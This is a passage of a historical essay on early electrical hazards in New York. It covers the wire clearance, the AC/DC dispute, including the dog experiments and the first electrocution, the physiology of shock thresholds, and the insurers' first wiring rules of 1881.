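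The crews cut down miles of wire that winter. A cable printed in the *Otago Daily Times* reported that the Brush company had discharged all of its roughly 500 men and that the city was preparing to go back to gas. The London paper *Money* concluded that public electric lighting in New York had "utterly collapsed". The *New York Evening Post* saw no reason to think the city would give up electric lighting, and the city kept it.

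Historians disagree about how thorough the clearance was. According to CUNY's account, all the poles came down over the next few years. Mandelstam writes that many lines stayed on poles and rooftops for decades, and reprints an 1895 letter from a homeowner who had found the telephone company using the clothes poles on her roof. Both may be right if CUNY's account describes the main streets of Manhattan and Mandelstam's describes the whole city.

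### Would burial only move the danger?

Most people wanted the wires underground. The medical journal the *Lancet* urged this in 1888, in a passage that the Waikato Times' *A New Danger* reprinted, and a coroner's report on one of the 1889 deaths did the same. Edison objected to burying wires that carried thousands of volts, though his own mains, which carried 110 or 220 volts, had run beneath the streets since 1882.

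Edison argued in the *North American Review* in November 1889 that no known insulation could hold a high voltage for long, and that moisture and coal gas would damage it underground. When it failed, the current would jump to other wires in the same conduit, including telephone wires and low-voltage lighting wires. These would carry it into homes and offices, where people handled electrical fittings freely because they believed them harmless. Burying the wires would therefore move the deaths to "man-holes, houses, stores, and offices". He added that nobody would propose to make a nitroglycerine factory in the city safe by putting it underground.

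His one striking piece of evidence was an accident near the corner of William and Wall Streets, where two of his own company's buried conductors had crossed. At only 110 volts, the fault melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones for three or four feet around. He asked what 2,000 volts would have done. The accident showed that buried wires could fail violently, but he also said it had put no member of the public in danger, so it was weak evidence that buried faults would kill people.

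Edison wanted a limit on voltage, just as cities already limited steam boiler pressure. He proposed 600 or 700 volts for direct current and would have liked to ban alternating current altogether. He admitted that lower voltages cost more. Splitting a 2,000-volt circuit of forty arc lamps into four 500-volt circuits took two and a half times as much copper. The president of the city's Board of Health also came to favour a limit, backed by inspection, according to the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It*. The proposal suited Edison's business, but a lower voltage does drive less current through a body.

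Even Brown, who shared Edison's dislike of alternating current, did not fully agree with him about burying the wires. In 1888 he wrote that burial would "largely diminish the risk" but would not cure the trouble. He made an exception for alternating current, which he thought would be more dangerous in houses if it came from underground. His main remedies were waterproof insulation, a limit of fifty lamps on most circuits, and a device that would stop the dynamo as soon as any part of the loop touched the ground. That device would have dealt with the kind of fault that killed Streiffer, whether the wires ran overhead or underground.

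During the same winter, explosions in the new underground conduits became "alarmingly numerous", according to a cabled report in the Otago Daily Times. Gas leaked in from old mains and sparks set it off. One blast threw several tons of pavement into the air and injured people walking past. In January 1915, two cables that fed manholes at Broadway and 52nd Street short-circuited, and their burning insulation filled the railway tunnels below with smoke. One person died and hundreds were hurt, as The Bowery Boys' *The Horror Underground* (2015) recounts.

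Shocks in the street also continued. In 2004 one killed a woman walking her dog in Manhattan's East Village. *Big Apple a live wire* (Electrical Review, 2004) reports that the electric company then found stray voltage on 157 of the 100,000 street-light columns it had inspected, or about one in 640.

Edison was right that burial would move some faults into manholes, and these were a real hazard, but the evidence is against his larger claim that burial would increase the danger. If buried high-voltage wires had regularly killed people in houses and offices, New York would hardly have kept burying them. Burial also removed the cause of the best-known accidents, because a snapped telegraph wire cannot fall across a cable in a conduit.

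Chicago and most large European cities already required companies to bury high-voltage lines, so comparing them with New York could have tested whether burying lines reduced deaths. Edison attributed New York's higher number of accidents to its having more wires per square mile than any other American city. He may have been right, but that is not a reason to leave the wires overhead. A fair comparison would need deaths per mile of high-voltage circuit in New York and Chicago, and neither Edison nor his opponents made one.

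### Five deaths or twenty-five?

Westinghouse replied to Edison in the *North American Review* that December. Citing coroners' records for 1888, he wrote that streetcars and gas lighting had killed 87 people in New York that year, while electric current had killed five. He also claimed that alternating current had not killed anyone at home. He was an interested party, and his figures are hard to check against the mayors' papers, in which NYC Municipal Archives found few statistics on electrocution. Five deaths is believable, though, because Brown had named three of the 1888 victims by June of that year.

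But electric wires killed more people in 1889, when Westinghouse was writing, than in 1888. The Auckland Star's *Deaths from Electricity* (1890) repeats a count from the London *Daily News* of 25 deaths in New York within two years. If both this count and the 1888 figure are right, about twenty people died in 1889, four times as many as the year before. In a city of roughly 1.5 million, that raised the yearly risk from about one in 300,000 to one in 75,000. Streetcars and gas together still killed far more people, but they also had far more users, so the totals don't show whether a streetcar ride was more dangerous than a walk under the wires.

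The same article gives a national total of 116 deaths since 1880, which it says came from official records. The total includes only deaths reported with names and details, and the article says experts put the true number at 200 or more. Brown probably contributed to the list. It uses his unusual category of "pulsating" current, and its figure of 44 deaths from alternating current is close to the 40 he gave Edison in *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison, November 7th, 1889*.

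The list's total may be roughly right, but its division of deaths by type of current is wrong. It has 72 deaths up to 1887 and 44 in the next two years, with all 44 attributed to alternating current. Yet Brown himself had blamed pulsating current for the deaths of Streiffer and Witte in 1888 and of a fireman in Massachusetts in September 1889. The compiler either left those deaths out or moved them to the alternating-current column. Brown had also said in 1888 that Westinghouse's systems had killed thirty people, but when the *Electrical Engineer* investigated, it could attribute at most two of the deaths to them.

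The London *Electrician* went further and said that interested parties had deliberately spread exaggerated reports. Some newspaper figures were certainly too high as a general rate. In October 1889 the Worcester *Spy* put deaths from lighting wires at two or three men a week, or 100 to 150 a year, about as many as the *Daily News* had counted in nine years. The figure was closer to the truth for that autumn, which was unusually bad, but it was still high. Brown's list has at least nine deaths nationwide in the six weeks before the *Spy* wrote, or about three every two weeks.

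### Why a small total could hide a large risk

Most of the dead worked on or near the wires. Edison said so in 1889, and five of the six New Yorkers on Brown's list that autumn were employees of lighting or telegraph companies. To calculate a death rate for linemen, we would need the number at work each year, which none of these lists gives. We can roughly estimate the rate for one firm, the Brush company, because it had about 500 men when it shut down.

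At least two Brush linemen died in 1888 and 1889: Murray, and a man named James Powers in September 1889. If the company employed 500 men throughout, that makes 1,000 man-years of work:

2 deaths ÷ (500 men × 2 years) = 2 deaths per 1,000 men a year, or 200 per 100,000.

For the public, suppose that all 25 New Yorkers in the *Daily News* count had been passers-by, which greatly overstates their risk:

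25 deaths ÷ (1,500,000 people × 2 years) = about 0.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

On these figures, a Brush employee was about 240 times as likely to die from the wires as an ordinary New Yorker. Two deaths are too few to give a precise rate. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 25 to 700 per 100,000, but even 25 is about thirty times the public's rate. The linemen's risk must have been higher than the average for all employees, because the 500 presumably included men who never climbed a pole.

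Westinghouse could therefore truthfully say that electricity killed few New Yorkers, even though a lineman's job might well kill him. A 2 in 1,000 risk of death each year adds up to about 4 percent over a twenty-year career.

During the public panic over electric wires, the debate paid much more attention to people on the street and at their own front doors than to linemen. Brown wrote that the few victims of steady direct current "were responsible for their fate", because they were employees and should have known better. That was unfair, because even a careful lineman could not see whether a wire was live. It made no sense for someone like Feeks, who died from another company's current on a wire he had good reason to think was safe.

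New York's clearance did not protect linemen in other cities. In April 1894, Amos Waters and another lineman for the Bell telephone company in Philadelphia died after touching an electric-light wire. The Ann Arbor Register's *Death From A Live Wire* reported the deaths in a few lines and added that two other men were seriously injured.

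## Experiments on electric shock and the dispute over alternating current

The deaths in New York couldn't show whether alternating current was more dangerous than direct current, because nobody knew how much current had passed through each victim or for how long. Experimenters could control both. In July 1888 Harold Brown and Arthur Kennelly, an electrician on Edison's staff, began killing dogs with each kind of current to compare them. Their main finding, that alternating current was more dangerous, was roughly right. But Brown's public demonstrations were poor evidence for it, and he and Edison used the finding to argue for rules it did not support.

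### Dogs in Edison's laboratory

In June, Brown had demanded a 300-volt limit on alternating current, and the companies that sold it insisted it was safe. He wrote in a circular, *Publication, Harold P Brown, December 1888*, that he had then approached Edison, "whom I had never before met", wanting only to borrow instruments. Edison offered him his private laboratory in West Orange, New Jersey, and assigned Kennelly to help.

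In the first attempt, on 6 July, Kennelly could test only direct current because the device for alternating the current had short-circuited, as he recorded in *Technical Note, Arthur Edwin Kennelly, July 6th, 1888*. He wrapped a fox terrier's forefeet in damp cotton waste and bare copper wire and applied 1,400 volts for about five seconds. The dog survived, and Kennelly then killed it with several more shocks.

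Three days later he tested shocks on two more dogs, as he noted in *Technical Note, Arthur Edwin Kennelly, July 9th, 1888*. One died some minutes after a two-second shock of 800 volts DC. The other survived one second at 290 volts DC, then two seconds at the same voltage with the current reversing 11 times a second. It died after three seconds at 800 volts with 17 reversals a second. So 800 volts had killed a dog with each kind of current, but the dog killed with alternating current had already received two shocks.

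Kennelly's readings also show why voltage is a poor measure of a shock. He found a resistance of about 7,500 ohms between the wires on the first dog's legs. By Ohm's law, 800 volts should have driven about 0.11 amps through it. He recorded 0.1 amps at the start of the shock and 1 amp at the end, which means that the dog's resistance had fallen to about 800 ohms within two seconds while the voltage stayed the same.

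He carried on through the month and published his conclusions in *Letter from Arthur Edwin Kennelly to New York World, August 20th, 1888*. In September he set out the voltages for Frank Hastings, the treasurer of the Edison Electric Light Company, in *Letter from Arthur Edwin Kennelly to Frank Seymour Hastings, September 6th, 1888*:

| Kind of current | Volts that killed a dog within 30 seconds | Volts that killed a dog within 2 seconds |
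|---|---|---|
| Direct | 300 to 700 | 900 to 2,100 |
| Alternating | 100 to 250 | 300 to 750 |

Kennelly estimated that alternating current was on average two and a half to three times as deadly as direct current, though he thought dogs varied too much for an exact figure. He didn't say how many dogs each range was based on. Still, the ranges for the two currents don't overlap for shocks of the same length, which makes them better evidence than anything Brown showed in public.

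### The demonstrations at Columbia College

On 30 July 1888 Brown invited electricians and reporters to a lecture room at Columbia's School of Mines. He told them he represented no company and had no financial interest in the result. He experimented on a 76-pound Newfoundland dog, muzzled and caged, with electrodes on a foreleg and a hind leg. According to Good, a writer on the history of executions, Brown began with 300 volts of direct current and worked up to 1,000. The dog yelped more and more but lived, and some of the audience walked out. Brown then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current.

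Someone objected that the earlier shocks had weakened the dog. Brown sent for another, which was to receive only alternating current, but an officer of the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals stopped him. A few days later, Brown held a second demonstration and killed three dogs with alternating current, as the New York Sun's *Electric Death for Dogs* reported on 4 August. This answered the objection about earlier shocks, but it couldn't show that the dogs would have survived direct current.

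A worse flaw in the first demonstration was that Brown changed the length of the shock along with the kind of current, so the audience couldn't tell which had killed the dog. Invention & Technology's *Inventing Electrocution* describes a relay that cut off the direct current almost as soon as Brown applied it. He didn't use the relay for the alternating current. By Kennelly's figures, direct current needed at least 900 volts to kill a dog in two seconds but might need only 300 if it stayed on for thirty seconds. A dog that survived brief shocks at 1,000 volts could well have died at 500 volts if Brown had left the current on.

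In a fairer test, the experimenter would have given each dog one shock and chosen the type of current at random. He would have used the same electrodes and duration every time, and reported the amps that passed through the animal as well as the volts.

Brown's critics also made mistakes. P. H. Van der Weyde attacked the experiments in a paper to the National Electric Light Association, a trade body. In *Letter from Arthur Edwin Kennelly to Electrical Review (N.Y. City)*, Kennelly called Van der Weyde's point about the Newfoundland dog "undeniable". But Van der Weyde had also calculated that Brown must have used about 82,000 volts, from a machine that Kennelly said was built for 100-volt lamps. *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) recounts that the association then resolved that neither alternating nor direct current was dangerous, which was plainly false by the summer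 of 1888. In 1895, alternating current accidentally killed the engineer Franklin Pope, who had advocated its use.

### What the Edison company contributed

Hastings had evidently asked Kennelly about a statement in his letter to the *World* that 3,000 volts of alternating current would probably be enough for an execution. The figure was awkward for the company because readers might infer that the 1,000 volts in a typical street circuit would not kill. Kennelly declined to change it, explaining that nobody knew what it took to kill a man for certain, though he suspected that 300 volts with good contact would kill slowly. He offered to say this publicly "if so doing would help you in any way".

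In August 1889 the *New York Sun* printed 45 letters stolen from Brown's desk. They showed him working with the Edison company and with Thomson-Houston, another of Westinghouse's rivals. In one, Hastings asked him to send his pamphlets to legislators in Missouri. Hughes considers the letters authentic, partly because Brown offered a $500 reward for the thief and complained that the *Sun* had published some of his papers.

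None of this proves that Kennelly's readings were false, and later measurements support his main result. The company's help had more effect on which results reached the public than on the readings themselves. The Newfoundland's death made the news, but three weeks earlier Kennelly had killed a dog with 800 volts of direct current, and he recorded that result only in his notebook.

### Two calves, a horse and William Kemmler

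New York had meanwhile decided to replace hanging with electrocution. Alfred Southwick, a Buffalo dentist, had been promoting the idea since 1881, when he saw a man die at a generator. In July 1887 the physician George Fell tested electricity on stray dogs in Buffalo, as he reported in *Experiments Bearing on the Infliction of the Death Penalty by Electricity*. When Southwick asked Edison for advice, Edison recommended alternating current and named Westinghouse as its main American manufacturer. The law the governor signed in June 1888 did not specify the kind of current, and the Medico-Legal Society of New York, a group of doctors and lawyers, took up the question.

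Some people objected that dogs were too small to stand in for men, so on 5 December Brown tested larger animals at West Orange, with Edison and members of the society watching. His notes, which survive in *Technical Note, Arthur Edwin Kennelly, Harold P Brown, December 6th, 1888*, show that the tests went less smoothly than his publicity suggested. The first calf stood up again nine minutes after a thirty-second shock, because the voltage had fallen from 1,100 to 100 when Brown closed the circuit. He then killed it with 770 volts for eight seconds. A second calf died after five seconds.

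The horse survived three shocks, including one of fifteen seconds, and died during a fourth that lasted twenty-five. By then the wet cotton around its legs was steaming. Brown had measured the horse's resistance as 11,000 ohms, compared with 3,200 for the first calf, and he judged the voltage from a row of seven glowing lamps. If each lamp took about 100 volts, the total was about 700 volts and the horse's initial current was around 0.06 amps. The calf's current, at 770 volts, was 0.24 amps, about four times as much.

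Brown did not try direct current on any of these animals, so the tests could show that alternating current could kill a man-sized animal, but not that it was deadlier than direct current. A week later the society recommended alternating current for executions. Brown soon called it the "executioner's current" in his circular. He also challenged Westinghouse to a duel in which each man would take shocks of rising voltage, Westinghouse from alternating current and Brown from direct. Westinghouse did not accept, and Brown's own findings suggested that accepting would have been dangerous.

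The state then hired Brown to supply the generators. With help from Edison and Thomson-Houston, he secretly bought used Westinghouse machines so that the first electrocution would publicize the danger of Westinghouse's product.

The first man to die in the electric chair was William Kemmler of Buffalo, who had murdered Matilda Ziegler with an axe in March 1889. His lawyers argued that electrocution was cruel. In *Letter from Arthur Edwin Kennelly to Harold P Brown, June 29th, 1889*, written on Edison's behalf before the hearing, Kennelly conceded that one objection had weight, which was that the current might burn the prisoner. He added that nobody yet knew how much a man could receive without burns. Edison testified that alternating current was certain to kill if properly applied. The defence produced a dog named Dash that had survived a shock from it. Kemmler lost, and the United States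 Supreme Court let the sentence stand.

At Auburn prison on 6 August 1890, the staff passed current at roughly 1,000 volts between Kemmler's scalp and the base of his spine for about fifteen seconds. Two doctors pronounced him dead. Another noticed blood oozing from a cut on his thumb, which meant his heart was still beating. The staff turned the current on again for much longer, and it burned and killed him.

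Edison had written the previous November that passing alternating current through any living body "means instantaneous death", but Kemmler was still alive after the first fifteen seconds. Some witnesses blamed the doctors for stopping too soon, and others blamed twenty lamps wired in series with the chair, which would have reduced the current. Edison blamed the electrodes and said the current should have entered through the hands. Officials tried his method on Charles McElvaine in 1892, and it also failed.

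### How a shock stops the heart

Kennelly believed that electricity killed mainly through the nerves, because a dog's heart usually kept beating for some time after the animal seemed dead. Physiologists eventually found that the most important effect at household voltages is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood.

Doctors had known about fibrillation for decades before 1899, the year accounts often give for this discovery. *Electrophysiological Mechanisms of Ventricular Fibrillation Induction* (Chattipakorn, Shinlapawittayatorn and Chattipakorn, 2005) dates the first description to 1842 and the first use of electricity to induce fibrillation to 1850. John McWilliam, a Scottish physiologist, later proposed that fibrillation could explain sudden death in people, according to *The Magnificent Century of Cardiothoracic Surgery Part 8*.

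In 1899 Jean-Louis Prévost and Frédéric Battelli of Geneva found that a weak alternating current could start fibrillation in a dog and that a stronger current could stop it. The stronger shock failed if fibrillation had lasted more than two minutes, according to *Defibrillation in children*. Battelli concluded that low voltages killed through the heart and high voltages by stopping the breathing, a view that *Progress in Phototherapy* (1902) summarised for British doctors. This helps explain how one man could survive a violent shock while another died from a mild one. It may also explain some of the beating hearts that misled Kennelly.

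*Conduction of Electrical Current to and Through the Human Body* (Fish and Geddes, 2009) explains that alternating current is better at starting fibrillation because nerve and muscle cells respond mainly to changes in voltage. A steady direct current stimulates the body chiefly when it starts and stops, while ordinary mains current stimulates it on every cycle, 50 or 60 times a second. For a short part of each heartbeat, as the muscle recovers from contracting, a stimulus can throw the heart into fibrillation. An alternating-current shock that lasts longer than a heartbeat will always stimulate the heart during that period, but a direct-current shock may start and stop outside it.

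Fish and Geddes give these thresholds in milliamperes, or thousandths of an amp:

| Effect | Alternating current at 60 cycles | Direct current |
|---|---|---|
| Hand can't let go of a wire | between 6 and 22 mA for most adults | about 300 mA |
| Fibrillation, shock longer than 2 seconds | 50 mA | 150 mA |
| Fibrillation, shock shorter than 0.2 seconds | about 500 mA | about 500 mA |

The muscles that close the hand are stronger than those that open it, so someone who grips a wire carrying alternating current may be unable to let go. The shock then lasts long enough for the lower fibrillation threshold to apply. Sweat and a tighter grip also reduce the skin's resistance, which increases the current.

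In the mid-twentieth century, the American engineer Charles Dalziel worked out a formula for the current that can cause fibrillation. It divides a constant, which depends on body weight, by the square root of the shock's duration. A shock that lasts four times as long is therefore dangerous at half the current. Engineers still use the formula. *Mitigation of inductive coupling effects on buried pipelines using gradient control conductors*, for example, applies it to protecting people who might touch a pipeline near a power line.

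Today's international standard, IEC 60479-1, has similar values. For a shock of several seconds from the left hand to both feet, the risk of fibrillation begins at about 40 mA of alternating current and about 150 mA of direct current. These thresholds are uncertain because researchers cannot deliberately fibrillate healthy volunteers and have relied on animals, corpses and milder shocks to living people. *Computational models for contact current dosimetry at frequencies below 1 MHz* (Schneeweiss, Panescu and colleagues, 2020) calls the scientific basis for such standards very limited. But even a sizeable error in either threshold would leave alternating current the more dangerous of the two in a long shock. The ratio of three or four is also close to the one Kennelly found in his experiments on dogs.

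### The danger of household voltage

Edison's system supplied 110 volts, and he called direct current at up to 200 volts "harmless". Whether that was true depended on the customer's skin. A dry, calloused hand can have a resistance of about 100,000 ohms, and wet skin might bring the whole body's resistance down to about 1,000. Ohm's law gives:

Dry skin: 110 volts ÷ 100,000 ohms = 0.0011 amps, or about 1 mA.

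Wet skin: 110 volts ÷ 1,000 ohms = 0.11 amps, or 110 mA.

A person can barely feel 1 mA of mains current, according to *Electrical Injury and Wandering Atrial Pacemaker*. But 110 mA of alternating current is five times the level at which hardly anyone can let go of the conductor, and more than twice the level that can cause fibrillation in a long shock.

If the 110 mA is direct current, it is below the 150 mA threshold, so Edison's customers had some protection, but not enough to justify the word "harmless". His three-wire system had 220 volts between its outer wires, which would drive 220 mA through the same wet person. Where the skin is cut or soaked through, the body's resistance falls to little more than its internal resistance of about 300 ohms, and even 110 volts could drive more than 350 mA.

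Edison mistakenly treated what usually happened to people with dry hands as a property of the current. His own assistant had told the *World* in 1888 that moisture and a larger contact area could reduce the body's resistance "almost to any limit".

The danger was greater in homes with alternating current, because the transformer that protected people from the street voltage still delivered about 50 or 100 volts indoors. Kennelly had already killed dogs with as little as 100 volts. McGlogan (1935) reported in *Electric Shock* that W. B. Kouwenhoven of Johns Hopkins University had found that 60 volts could kill if the contact was good enough. Household voltage was an overlooked hazard. Edison and Westinghouse disagreed about the street wires, but each told customers that his own supply was safe indoors.

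### Is either kind of current more dangerous?

People who retell the dispute today sometimes say that neither kind of current is more dangerous. Many doctors disagree. *Electrical safety in a hospital setting*, a review, calls alternating current "far more dangerous", for example. Each claim is true of some shocks.

If someone with a resistance of 1,000 ohms touches a 2,000-volt arc-lighting wire and completes the circuit, the current is 2 amps. That is 40 times the threshold for alternating current and 13 times the threshold for direct current, so either could easily kill. Doctors had noticed by the early 1900s that both were deadly at high voltage. *Progress in Phototherapy and Electro-Therapeutics* reported that 1,000 volts was fatal with either current, but that alternating current was much more unpleasant at 100 to 200 volts. Kouwenhoven found that direct current was more dangerous than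 alternating current at high voltage. He also found very rapid alternations relatively harmless, so which current is more dangerous depends on frequency as well as voltage.

The claim that alternating and direct current are equally dangerous is therefore roughly true for New York's high-voltage street wires and for shocks of less than a fifth of a second. It is false for a person gripping a household wire, where alternating current at mains frequency is about three times as dangerous as direct current. This slightly weakens the case made by Edison's campaign, because he and Brown directed their alarm mainly at street wires, where the kind of current mattered least.

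### The limits that Brown and Edison proposed

Brown wanted to cap alternating current at 300 volts. He said in his circular that the companies would need only "about twice as much additional wire," or three times the original amount. That estimate was far too low. Delivering the same power at 300 volts instead of 1,000 takes 3.3 times the current, which wastes about eleven times as much heat in the wire (3.3 × 3.3). A company would need about eleven times as much copper to bring the waste back down. The cap would have taken away alternating current's main advantage over Edison's system.

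Brown's limit for alternating current was also much stricter than his limit for direct current. He allowed most arc circuits fifty lamps, or about 2,500 volts, which was eight times his limit for alternating current, although Kennelly had found alternating current at most three times as dangerous. Brown justified the gap by saying alternating current leaked to the ground strongly enough to kill someone who touched a single wire. His argument had some basis, because a long wire can pass some alternating current to the ground even through sound insulation. But by his own account, two of the New Yorkers killed that spring had each died from a single contact with a direct-current circuit.

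Edison showed a similar bias in preferring a 600- or 700-volt limit on direct current but a ban on alternating current. Kennelly's dogs had died at 300 to 700 volts of direct current when the shock lasted half a minute. If Edison considered 600 or 700 volts safe enough, the two-and-a-half- to threefold difference in lethal voltage implied a limit of about 200 to 280 volts for alternating current, enough to light a house. A consistent limit would still have hurt Westinghouse, but it would have left alternating current legal.

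Edison used a true finding to argue for a ban that served his own interests. Kennelly had measured which current killed a dog more easily at a given voltage. To justify a ban, Edison also had to show that people would often touch the wires, that better insulation or equipment could not protect them, and that the current he left legal was safe. He mostly asserted these things. Someone who checked only the experiment would have found it broadly sound and might have accepted the ban too.

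Edison may have believed what he said. In a private letter of November 1886, before the public quarrel, he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. Edison's company also owned patents for a complete alternating system, so he could have profited from the current he wanted to ban, but he wrote that he had persuaded the company not to sell one. But Westinghouse was taking his company's business, and a rise in copper prices in 1887 had made direct current even more expensive. Fear and self-interest probably both moved him, and neither is evidence of whether the rule was a good one.

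Legislators could look at who would benefit from restricting alternating current. According to Hughes, opponents of a Virginia bill against high-voltage alternating current pointed out in February 1890 that only two of the state's fourteen electrified towns and cities used the Edison system. The bill failed, and Brown never got his 300-volt limit in New York either.

Elihu Thomson, the chief inventor at Thomson-Houston, shared Edison's worry that street voltage could break through a transformer into a house. He advised his company against alternating current until he had devised a way to protect the transformer, and the company began selling alternating-current equipment in 1887. Thomson also had a commercial interest, but his remedy addressed the fault that would have killed customers. In 1892 his company merged with Edison's to form General Electric, which sold equipment for both alternating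 and direct current.

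## Insurers' fire records and the first wiring rules

The fire insurers had wiring rules years before Brown asked for a limit on voltage. O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* quotes a letter of 6 May 1881 in which Edison told the New York Board of Fire Underwriters that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". He was probably responding to the alarm over an accident that worried the city's insurance men, which the New York Post's *Fire from Electric Wires* had described the day before.

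Edison's claim was fair for his lamp, whose filament glowed inside sealed glass. But it covered the whole system, including the wires, and he had reason to know it was false. In 1880 he had patented a fuse, a piece of metal that melts and breaks the circuit when too much current flows. A system with no possible danger from fire would not need one. Years later, in *Dangers of Electric Lighting*, he described the 110-volt fault that melted iron tubing under Wall Street.

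Edison's associate Charles Batchelor relied on a weak test that August, while showing the system in Paris. Officials came to examine the wiring shortly after a watchman discovered a fire. According to *Letter from Charles Batchelor to Sherburne Blake Eaton*, Batchelor held a covered wire in a flame to show them that the insulation would not burn. This showed that the covering could survive an outside flame, but not what would happen if the wire itself overheated or touched another one.

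Few insurers knew enough to object. In November 1881 a California insurance man had to give other underwriters a talk on the hazard of electric lighting. He knew nothing about it, so he asked Edison for information, as *Letter from Edw N D Payne to Thomas Alva Edison* shows. The insurers of New England's mills did not depend on the seller for information, because they could study fires in the mills they insured.

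### Twenty-three fires in the mills

Mills took an early interest in electric light. CT Explored's *The Bright Lights of Willimantic* describes two managers of a Connecticut thread company who were following Brush's work on arc lamps in 1878. In the best-known record of what happened next, the mills' mutual insurers counted 23 fires within six months, after 65 lighting installations. The count apparently came from C. J. H. Woodbury, who worked for the insurers.

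Later accounts disagree about what he counted. Earley writes that electrical fires broke out in 23 of the 65 New England mills that the mutuals insured. O'Reilly reports at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of 1881. Earley's wording can't be quite right, because the mutuals insured far more than 65 mills. At one time, 150 or more of the mills they insured used kerosene lamps. The 65 were presumably the mills that had put in electric light.

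If there were 23 fires, the rate was:

23 fires ÷ 65 installations = 0.35 fires per installation in six months, or about 0.7 a year.

It matters little whether Woodbury meant 23 fires or 23 mills with fires. Twenty-three fires striking at random would have hit about 19 mills, a few of them more than once. If 23 different mills had fires, there were probably about 28 fires in total, or 0.44 per installation.

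The length of exposure matters more. If the mills installed their 65 systems at a steady pace over the six months, the average system had run for only three months when the count ended. The yearly rate would then be about 1.4 fires per installation instead of 0.7. The small count alone would also allow a six-month rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5 fires per installation. Even the lowest rate means one fire for every five installations in half a year, which is a very bad record for a lighting system.

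The rate counts a scorched beam and a ruined mill equally, so it doesn't show how much the fires cost. Atkinson says they caused no very heavy loss in the first year. Suppose a mill carries $50,000 of insurance and has 0.7 electrical fires a year. If the average fire does $100 of damage, the insurer needs an extra 14 cents per $100 of cover to pay for them. If the average is $5,000, the insurer needs an extra $7 per $100, more than four times the highest rate Atkinson's company charged in 1850.

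The count also doesn't separate arc lamps from incandescent ones. Arc lighting reached the mills first, so arc systems probably caused most of the fires. Edison's company was only beginning to sell to mills, and Edison Electric Light Co's *Bulletin #1*, of January 1882, mentions an installation at the Merrimack Mills in Lowell. It would have been unfair to judge Edison's lamps by the arc-light record, but a clean record for his lamps would not have proved much either. If five of the 65 mills had used his lamps, and those lamps were as dangerous as the other lighting, there would still have been about a one in six chance that none of the five had a fire.

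Finally, the count omits the fires that gas and oil would have caused in the same mills. The Edison Electric Light Co tried to make this comparison in its *Bulletin #15* of December 1882, which attributed 2,571 fires and 78 deaths to gas. These totals are much larger than 23, but gas lit far more buildings, so they do not show which light was safer.

The mutuals therefore had no proof that electric light was worse than what it replaced. They would have needed that proof to justify refusing to insure mills that used it, but they could justify a wiring rule just by knowing that installations were catching fire in ways a cheap change could prevent.

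### The New York rules, one at a time

New York's insurers had seen fires too. On 26 November 1881 the American Architect and Building News, a Boston weekly, reported that people blamed electric light for several recent fires in the city and elsewhere. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters had referred the matter to a committee of seven, which seems to have finished within a few weeks. The board adopted its rules on 19 October, less than six months after Edison's letter. The board's *Text of 1881 "Code"* fits on a page.

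The board didn't say which fire prompted which rule. The best guide is a series of experiments by the Brush company in Philadelphia, which the American Architect and Building News described in January 1882. The experiments were probably too late to influence the board, but they show how each kind of fire could start.

**Overheated wires.** The board required wires to have 50 percent more conductivity than the lamps needed. Conductivity here means how easily a wire carries current, the inverse of its resistance. Suppose a wire that is just adequate has a resistance of 0.006 ohms per metre and carries 10 amps:

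Adequate wire: 10 × 10 × 0.006 = 0.6 watts of heat per metre.

A wire that meets the rule has a resistance of 0.006 ÷ 1.5 = 0.004 ohms per metre, so a current of 10 amperes produces 10 × 10 × 0.004 = 0.4 watts of heat per metre.

The heat falls by a third, and the temperature falls further because a thicker wire also has more surface to lose heat from. The margin protected an owner who later added a few lamps, since the current could rise by about 22 percent before the wire again gave off 0.6 watts per metre. This mattered mainly for incandescent lamps, because adding a lamp to a series arc loop does not raise the current.

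The rules required arc-light wires to be at least 8 inches apart and incandescent wires at least 2½ inches apart, fastened with non-conducting material. These distances kept loose wires from touching. They were much wider than needed to stop a spark between fixed wires, since 3,000 volts can jump only about a millimetre of cold air. The Brush company found that no arc formed between two bare wires held firmly a short distance apart. But when it shook the wires into contact for a moment, an arc started and kept burning after they separated, because hot gas conducts far better than cold air. The arc soon set fire to nearby wood. The fastenings therefore mattered as much as the distance. In the mills, one bare wire sometimes ran directly above another, so the two could touch if the upper wire sagged.

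A break in a single wire could also start an arc. When the Brush company cut a live wire and drew the ends apart, the current kept flowing across the gap. Just as the arc went out, the wires threw off a sheet of flame that could have set fire to things several inches away. Firm fastenings made such breaks less likely and less dangerous.

The board wanted wires "thoroughly insulated and doubly coated with some approved material". The Brush company showed that damp could make covered wires start a fire. It fastened two cotton-covered wires to a piece of wood, an inch apart. Nothing happened while the wood was dry, but when someone wetted it between the wires, it steamed, then smoked and burned. The magazine said that hardly anyone had suspected this danger. A second coat helped only if it kept water out, and the cotton and paint that insurers approved did this badly. The board had no laboratory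 to test which materials deserved approval, though Underwriters Laboratories later helped to provide such testing.

Several rules were meant to keep current from straying into metal. Electricians had to keep wires 8 inches from metal and, where wires passed through a floor or partition, protect them from touching any. If one side of a circuit is connected to the ground, through a gas pipe for example, current can escape from the other side through anything damp. When the Brush company connected one wire of a lamp to the ground and stood the lamp on a wet wooden floor, the water bubbled and the boards caught fire. The rules also required insulation on the metal frames of chandeliers. Many chandeliers hung from gas pipes, so a bare wire touching the frame could send current into the pipe, and an arc there might burn a hole in it.

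Surveyors had to be able to inspect the wires easily. An electrical adviser quoted in the New Zealand Herald in January 1888 explained that fires from bad installations had broken out between floors and ceilings, behind wainscoting and under roofs. A fire in such a place could spread for some time before anyone noticed.

An arc lamp drops glowing fragments of carbon as its rods burn away. The board now banned open arc lamps and required each arc lamp to have a glass globe closed at the bottom, a rule that did not apply to Edison's lamps. In mills, shop windows and other places with inflammable goods, the globe also needed a chimney with a device to catch sparks.

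A building that took its electricity from outside had to have a shut-off where the wires came in, and someone had to turn off the supply when the lights were not in use. With the supply off, current could not set fire to a wet board between two wires, so the rule removed that danger during hours when nobody was there to see smoke.

### What the rules left out

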